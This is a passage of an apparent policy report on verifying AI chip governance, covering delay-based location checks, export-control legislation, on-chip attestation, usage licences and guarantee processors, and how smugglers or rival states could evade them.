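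*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale that comes closer to testing a tool against someone who is trying to cheat. Its AI Assurance Levels set out what auditors can and cannot conclude. Level 1 is the suggested baseline for the leading developers, and level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. According to Ansari, level 4 includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, and *Frontier AI Auditing* does not consider it feasible yet.

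The second standard comes from arms control. American officials argued during the Cold War that verification did not have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. The IAEA plans its inspections on a similar principle. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, because extracting it takes time.

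The same reasoning applies to AI chips. On the figures used earlier, 1,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Suppose inspectors search every 90 days, each search has a 50% chance of finding the chips, and the operator starts the day after a visit. The inspectors then have a 75% chance of finding the chips by day 180, which leaves 110 days to respond before the operator finishes. With 10,000 hidden chips, the operator would finish in 29 days, two months before the next visit. A search schedule that is adequate for a small hidden cluster can therefore be useless for a large one, unless the large one is much easier to spot from outside.

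This standard is easier to meet than requiring a tool that nobody can defeat. Ansari similarly argues that hardware should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals, because no chip will withstand every attack by a state. But the standard depends on someone responding effectively, and in North Korea even a very early warning did not lead to an effective response.

### How five past cases score

The scores below are judgements made with hindsight. They cover the laboratory emissions test before 2015 and nuclear safeguards since the Additional Protocol.

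| Test | Georgia's title hashes | Clipper chip | Laboratory emissions test | Certificate Transparency | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that matters to a decision | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound link from record to fact | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Trial against a cheat | None known | Failed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better than the simplest alternative | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
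| People with reason to install it and act | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Repair after a failure | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single "no" can be enough to make a tool fail. The emissions test is the hardest case to fit, because it lasted even though it gave false assurance about some cars for years. The tests on cheating and on the link to the facts therefore mainly show whether a tool deserves trust, while the other four better predict whether it will last. A government needs a tool that does both, and one that lasts without deserving trust may be worse than one that disappears.

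### Would the tests have rejected the successes?

The tests fit these cases partly because they came from them. Six tests with three possible grades each allow 729 patterns of scores, so it is easy to find one that separates five cases after the fact. A fairer trial would be to give graders only the documents from each scheme's launch, with its name and outcome hidden, and check whether their scores predict which schemes lasted. Estonia's KSI already fits poorly, because it has lasted without any publicly known case of catching a cheat.

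A strict grader would probably have rejected Certificate Transparency in 2013. Nobody had tried it against a real attacker, and certificate authorities had little reason to want their mistakes published. Chrome's built-in list, a simpler alternative, had already exposed the false Google certificate in 2011, although such a list could hardly cover every website. A more careful grader would have noticed that Google controlled a popular browser and could eventually make the logs compulsory. Google then phased in the requirement over three years, which gave everyone time to find problems.

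Nuclear safeguards would have done worse in the early 1970s, because inspectors had little power to look beyond declared material. But rejecting the safeguards would have been a mistake, because inspections made it harder to divert declared material unnoticed and gave the IAEA the staff and experience to take on wider powers in 1997.

The tests work better as a list of what to fix than as requirements that a tool must meet before it gets funding. A government can fund a trial of an untested tool and widen inspectors' rights later, as long as it admits those gaps in the meantime. It should be much more reluctant to fund a tool that nobody has a reason to use, or one whose algorithms nobody can replace, because those faults are hard to fix once the chips are in place.

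Good tools can also fail for political reasons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. Scoring such a failure under "people with reason to install it" is accurate but a little unfair to the engineers, who could not have fixed it. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that verification can make deception harder and more expensive, though it can't remove politics from technology.

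Politics can also change because a tool exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the Oxford report finds that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology, and that rules for AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. This is a reason to keep developing some tools that have no customer yet. American scientists, for example, had a working cable method for measuring nuclear explosions before the Soviet Union let them use it in Kazakhstan.

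## Can regulators verify where AI chips are?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, wants to know whether a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia, for example, is still there a year later. This is the most concrete claim about AI that governments want to verify, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has software that can check it.

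### How many chips go missing?

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure appears in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report on whether location checks would help enforce export rules.

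Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and researchers have to guess how much they missed. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is twice the known amount, but if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much. That smuggling happens is no longer disputed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to US senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

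Chips are easy to lose track of because Nvidia often doesn't sell them to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade and company records to trace several routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### How a delay check works

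A delay check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with its own secret key.

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

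A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and it has to go there and back:

```
maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) x signal speed

(10 ms / 2) x 200 km per ms = 1,000 km
```

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers slow messages down, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look further away than it is, so 1,000 km remains a safe upper limit. If the verifier knows that signing takes at least 4 ms, it can subtract that time and lower the limit to 600 km.

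A careful verifier would also allow for routes faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per ms, which raises the maximum distance for a 10 ms reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km. Even a 1,500 km limit can be precise enough. Hainan, an island in southern China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

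With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the water in Malaysia.

### Why a slow reply proves little

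A delay check can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose a chip takes 50 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore. The chip must then be within 5,000 km, a range that includes Beijing. But it could also be in the building next door, with a bad connection or software that deliberately delays the reply.

Regulators therefore have to require every exported chip to respond quickly to a landmark near its approved location, and investigate the chips that don't. They can't catch a smuggled chip by putting a landmark in China and waiting for a quick response, because the smuggler would delay the response.

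Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also shorten the delay by using private fibre and fast connections. The signal still can't travel faster than light, but it could fool a verifier who assumes it travels only as fast as ordinary internet traffic. If that traffic covers only 100 km per ms in a region, engineers may treat a 10 ms reply as proof that the chip is within 500 km. Someone with a direct private cable could pass that test from 1,000 km away.

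The calculation also assumes that the key has never left the chip. If a smuggler copied the key onto a cheap computer beside the landmark in Singapore, that computer would answer within a millisecond or two while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. The signature would be valid and the timing accurate, but they would show only where the key was. The check therefore depends on how well chips protect their keys. The verifier must also be able to trust the landmark, since anyone who controls it can report false times.

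Finally, Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion between export and installation. A chip can't respond while it is in a box. Tracking devices can cover part of that gap. American authorities have secretly put them in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

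### Inspections, paperwork and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay checks with other methods that could be in use within about a year. The ratings below are theirs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and shell companies |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Dummy equipment and false labels |
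| Live video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Serial numbers moved to other chips |
| Delay check | High | Not invasive | Stolen keys, private cables and compromised landmarks |

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of the real servers, which had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and, for stronger evidence, have a chip sign a message with its own key.

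In the least familiar of these methods, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 200 of a customer's 2,000 chips were missing, a request for 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. The owner would lose little, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

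CSET is more skeptical of returned chips. Feldgoise and his co-authors judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video, inventory software and satellite positioning all failed the security criterion. The two reports disagree less than their ratings suggest, since Avellar and Grunewald also worry about swapped serial numbers. An embassy could solve much of this problem by switching on the returned chip and checking its signature, though this would need more equipment and training.

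A written assurance from the company is cheaper than any of these methods, but it isn't verification as defined here, because the regulator would rely on the company's word. An inventory log has the same weakness if the company's own staff make the entries. It can still help in court, since a false statement to the government may be easier to prove than the smuggling itself.

Delay checks look inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. However, a simulation can't show how well real smugglers would adapt. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up, because someone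 has to check in person when a chip doesn't respond.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version unanimously in March 2026.

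The committee's version of the chip-tracking bill does not require delay checks. It lets the Commerce Department choose among methods that include software, firmware or hardware on the chip and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations among the options. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with a weak method.

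Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company might have time to move or replace equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the Super Micro case shows why it matters. Rehman also compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill:

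| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Issue a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, if they are appropriate | Commerce may, within two years of the assessment |

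If the committee's text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. The text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user.

In July 2026, supporters in Congress moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reported the next day that the text of the defence bill was expected within days. Congress has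 passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law, though its final wording could still differ from the committee's.

### What the chip industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

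Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But there is better evidence that the basic check is feasible. According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, which uses data from servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because software that works for honest customers may not work against smugglers.

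Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. On 30 November 2026, while the US government was scrutinising Nvidia's compliance with export rules, the company said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will continue to check some customers' sites in person.

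Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. Nvidia reportedly supports the signed replies only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Smugglers are thought to have taken 450,000 chips into China in two years, about four times as many as the software covered when Nvidia made its announcement.

A smuggler has no reason to run Fleet Intelligence, so a smuggled chip would normally not respond. A regulator can notice a missing response only if it knows which chips should be responding. This is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the paper behind many current proposals, recommends a central register of chips alongside delay checks. Making that register optional may be a more serious weakness in the bill than its long deadlines.

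### How location checks score on the six tests

Delay checks do well on the first test. "This chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore" is a precise claim, and if the chip fails the check, BIS can open an investigation or refuse the customer's next licence. The link from record to fact is better than in any of the blockchain land registers, because it relies on the speed of light rather than a clerk's entry. The link is still only partly sound because it depends on the key, the landmark and a complete register. Delay checks can't cover chips that were never registered.

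Nobody appears to have published a serious trial of location verification against someone trying to cheat, though one would not be expensive. BIS could give a hostile team twenty chips in one country, pay it a bonus for each one it made appear to be in another, and publish the results. Until someone runs such a trial, the high ratings from Avellar and Grunewald and from CSET are informed guesses about an opponent who hasn't yet had much reason to try. On-site inspections have at least been tested by real smugglers, who reportedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

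Delay checks can be run more often than site inspections, the simplest alternative. Software can request a reply from every chip several times a day, but inspectors can't visit every data centre every week. The two methods work best together, with inspectors using the results of the delay checks to choose which sites to visit.

Honest buyers have good reason to install the software because they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval. People who ignored Clipper could buy another phone, but buyers of the most advanced AI chips have few alternatives to American designs. That could change if Chinese chips improve or foreign customers come to distrust hardware that reports to an American company. The Center for AI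 Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that nobody would gain a key to customers' communications. This difference is real, but it may not reassure a foreign government that also distrusts the company.

Investigating the alarms would be harder. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would break down annually through ordinary faults, and each would stop responding just as a smuggled chip does. BIS already struggles to enforce the rules with its small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close its resource gap. Unless owners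 have to report and return broken chips, investigators could spend much of their time searching for them.

Some failures would be easy to repair and others very hard. Engineers can replace a landmark or update its software, and one stolen key affects only one chip. A flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be much worse, because Nvidia can't recall every chip it has sold. Nvidia's own version also depends on servers that Nvidia runs, so a government that relies on it would need a plan for taking over those servers.

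### What a correct location leaves unknown

A chip can stay at its licensed location while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

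American regulators have begun to treat this as a separate problem. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 16 November BIS announced a rule requiring a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, roughly what 750 H100 chips provide. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates any chips.

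Checking who uses the chips is more like banking regulation than measuring a signal. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters search company records for hidden owners, which they rate as moderately effective. The search can screen buyers before a sale, but it can't show who is using the chips six months later. To check that, they suggest that auditors examine how much computing capacity each cloud company has given each customer.

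It is even harder to establish what the chips are used for. An exporter can compare a customer's stated use with its line of business and question, for example, a furniture company's order for 2,000 AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, and a real AI company would pass it easily. An audit of the cloud provider could show that the company rented the chips for three months, but not whether it used them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one.

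## Can an AI chip be trusted to report on its own use?

An AI chip could in principle prove what it was used for by recording its own work and signing the record. Current AI chips can sign a report on the software that controls them, but they can't yet produce a trustworthy total of the operations they have performed. The main proposals for adding this ability have not been implemented.

### From the factory to a signed report

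*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, follows an attestation from start to finish:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, built-in code that nobody can alter loads the firmware, the chip's basic control software, and checks Nvidia's signature on it.
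3. The chip combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
4. The verifier, a program in a protected area of the server's main processor, collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the last one, so that tampered software on the server can't substitute a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service that Nvidia hasn't cancelled any of them.
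5. The chip signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of some part of its firmware or settings.
6. The verifier downloads the expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them. If they all match, it accepts the report.

The result describes the chip's state but contains little about its work. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the chip's model, the verifier's random number and whether the firmware checks were switched on. To learn which program is using the chip, the verifier needs a second attestation, from the main processor, with a hash of the software loaded at launch. Somebody then has to read that software to find out what it does, because a program called "safety test" would have a valid hash even if it tested nothing.

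The verifier therefore depends on a long list of parties:

| Party | What the verifier relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Design the chip honestly, protect its signing keys, and publish correct hashes and cancellations |
| TSMC and the plants that install the keys | Build the design unaltered and keep no copies of the keys |
| Microchip, on some boards | Supply a sound controller that checks the first firmware to load |
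| Intel, or another maker of the main processor | Protect the area where the verifier and the customer's program run |
| The operator of any outside verification service | Report the result honestly |
| Whoever reviewed the customer's program | Confirm that it does what its name suggests |
| The data centre's operator | Leave the hardware alone |

Using a second company's service doesn't necessarily shorten the list. For example, one Intel service checks the evidence from Intel's own processor but forwards the AI chip's evidence to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in the result.

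Outsiders can't fully check Nvidia's part either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identified six types of route for data between the main processor and the AI chip. It could not determine whether data was safe on one of them, the route that ordinary AI programs use, because Nvidia keeps the relevant software secret.

### What current chips protect

Chipmakers sell attestation and trusted execution environments together as "confidential computing". A typical customer might be a hospital that rents AI chips and doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read its patients' records.

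Nvidia's H100 was the first widely available AI chip with this feature. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the chip, but not the chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, according to the same paper. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes Blackwell servers that can protect chips in groups of one, two, four or eight.

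Protection also no longer slows chips much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one eight-chip server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, and training lost 10–13%. Poor configuration could raise the loss for inference to 30–40%. If training slowed by the same amount on 10,000 chips, the 29-day training run described earlier would take 32 or 33 days, which a developer could probably tolerate. But that run would need 1,250 such servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much protecting traffic between servers would slow it.

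They also took the security itself for granted. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated attestation on commercial processors. Intel and AMD have replied that such physical attacks fall outside their threat model, the list of attacks their products are meant to resist. That answer is reasonable for the hospital, whose cloud provider keeps strangers out of the building, but much less reassuring for a regulator who suspects the building's owner, because the owner has physical access to the machines.

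*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had already warned about this. It found that commercial chips already had most of the functions needed for on-chip governance, but that chipmakers don't usually design these functions to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

### Operation counters

The most direct way to enforce a limit on training would be to count operations on the chip. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because Nvidia built them to find faults and software can access them through the firmware.

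Even if every chip reported its operations accurately, a verifier would have difficulty calculating the size of a training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations spread evenly over 10,000 chips for 29 days uses 10²¹ operations on each. A chip used to answer customers' questions for the same period could show the same total. The verifier would need to know which chips worked together and on what, and to avoid counting the same work twice.

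### Usage licences

A licence limits what a chip can do without anyone having to interpret its records. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block controls some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works like a prepaid meter:

1. The block's allowance is zero when the chip is switched on.
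2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become useless.

The chip has to stop by default because an "off" signal might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room. The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks impractical, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

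Petrie estimates the space this would take on an H100:

```
one block:    9,000 gates x 4 transistors = 36,000, rounded up to 40,000
all blocks:   10,000 x 40,000 = 400 million transistors
share:        400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%
```

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is barely enough for a block once designers add defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block needed four times as many, the blocks together would take up only 2% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

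Running the licensing system could be harder. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can sign at that rate, but Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing key, so that no single theft exposes it. If the authority lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and making licences last for days to leave time to restore a broken connection.

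Ansari cites a RAND proposal for a simpler version, in which a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features already in their processors.

### A separate guarantee processor

The most ambitious design adds a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", to check the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this design a flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Both processors share a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

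Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records. Ten thousand of them could jointly sign a statement that a model took less than 10²⁵ operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. They could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue a large training run until the model had taken a required test. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could set the rules.

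A separate processor is also easier to inspect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that such a processor can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its makers could publish its whole design without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets. The paper suggests certifying the processor through a process like the one for the secure modules that hold cryptographic keys.

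But if the checks are all in one place, a single flaw could defeat them all. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, though they accept that early ones might have to compromise on security and support only simple rules.

### How close are these designs?

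Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Ansari collected them from policy and engineering papers, merged overlapping proposals and graded each on the four-level readiness scale described earlier. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade. Ansari also rated how useful each mechanism would be in domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many states, and industry self-regulation.

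Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most are mostly the least mature. On-chip counters, proof of training, flexHEGs and off-switches all still require research, and a system that lets training start only after several governments approve it cryptographically is still only an idea. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits treaties and is ready now. Domestic regulators can already use cloud companies' billing records and software that recognises training.

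These grades are one person's reading of published work, and Ansari says that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The review was also out of date on at least one point, because it repeated an earlier statement that confidential computing did not work across several AI chips. Blackwell servers can now run it across up to eight. The broader finding is still convincing, partly because a treaty tool has to withstand attacks by a state.

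When Ansari wrote, nobody had manufactured Petrie's off-switch or a flexHEG, and no complete prototype of either seems to have appeared since. There have been partial demonstrations. According to CNAS, for example, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict the use of an AI model in November 2023.

CNAS published the development estimate mentioned earlier, 18 months to four years, in January 2024. The new chips would then need about four more years to spread widely. Nearly three years have passed since, but the estimate counts from when chip firms start work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more optimistic about one version of the flexHEG. It estimates that engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and then fit it to existing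 chips, which would avoid much of the wait for old chips to wear out.

### Would a rival believe the chip?

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for China under American export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

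Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a blog post that they should not have kill switches either, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The Chinese government had another reason to cast doubt on the chip, since it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because outsiders can't examine the complete design.

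An older dispute shows how long such doubts can last. ECDSA, the signature scheme in Petrie's main off-switch design, uses a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. Many users share the same few standard curves, so anyone who knew of a secret weakness in one could forge many signatures. When NIST adopted a set of curves in 2000, it published a "seed" for each, a number whose hash determined part of the curve. This was supposed to show that nobody had chosen the curve for a hidden flaw. But the seeds came from the NSA without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. The NSA could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break.

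In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers and its AI model Claude found that the NSA had generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves with an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds with a separate program. In 2017, two cryptographers had described a method of rigging the curves that required a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA had picked the most convenient second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable results, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, which rules out that method. Valsorda still can't explain why the NSA skipped about half of the valid seeds, but the estimate allows for this by counting any of the first 16 results.

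Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, because it seemed implausible that the NSA knew of a weakness that nobody else had found in decades of research. A rival government has less reason to trust them. The NSA could have avoided 26 years of suspicion by publishing a few lines of code in 2000.

The makers of a guarantee processor could learn from this by publishing the design and the origin of every number in it. They would then have to show that the factory built that design. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration. Few organisations can compare the circuits of a modern chip with its design, whereas anyone with a computer can check the seeds.

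### How on-chip reports score on the six tests

The scores below are for attestation on current chips. Counters, licences and guarantee processors can't get a score for trials or repairs until someone builds them.

| Test | Domestic regulation | Agreement between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that matters to a decision | Yes, for a required safety test | Partly, because the chip can't prove a training total |
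| Sound link from record to fact | Partly | No |
| Trial against a cheat | Partly | Failed |
| Better than the simplest alternative | Yes, when the model must stay secret | Unclear |
| People with reason to install it and act | Yes | No |
| Repair after a failure | Partly | No |

Attestation's best domestic use is the confidential safety test described earlier. Unlike a signed log, the test ties the score to a particular model and test program. The regulator could also require the developer to run the test at an independent cloud company. The developer would then never touch the machine, which is much closer to the situation the chipmakers had in mind. The cloud company could still collude with the developer, but it would risk its own business.

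Customers also pay for confidential computing because they want privacy, so Nvidia has a reason to maintain it even if regulators lose interest. This is a considerable advantage over Clipper and most of the blockchain pilots.

Off-switches have no such market, since few buyers would pay for a chip that someone else can stop. Governments would have to require them or offer something in return. CNAS suggests that governments promise chip firms easier access to export markets if they build in certain security features. Licences would probably be most useful against smuggling. A location check can only reveal that a chip has stopped responding, while a licensing system that worked would make the chip useless to the smuggler. A government can usually stop a known data centre inside its own borders with a court order.

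Rival states are a much harder case. The operator may be a government with its own chip laboratories, and no independent cloud company would keep it away from the hardware. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically dissect thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the greater danger. But a few extracted keys might be enough to sign false reports if the verifier didn't also check that each key belonged to a chip it had inspected.

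Inspectors could make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. With regular inspections, a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough, and the chip's reports would mainly cover the time between visits.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see flexHEGs as offering their most distinctive advantages in agreements between states. But the two governments would have to decide who signs the licences. If every licence needs both signatures, either government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each government can license itself, so the licences restrain neither. Petrie and colleagues propose irrevocably permitting some work, which would limit the damage from a refusal. But the governments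 would have to agree in advance on which work was harmless, and inference that looks harmless today may not in three years.

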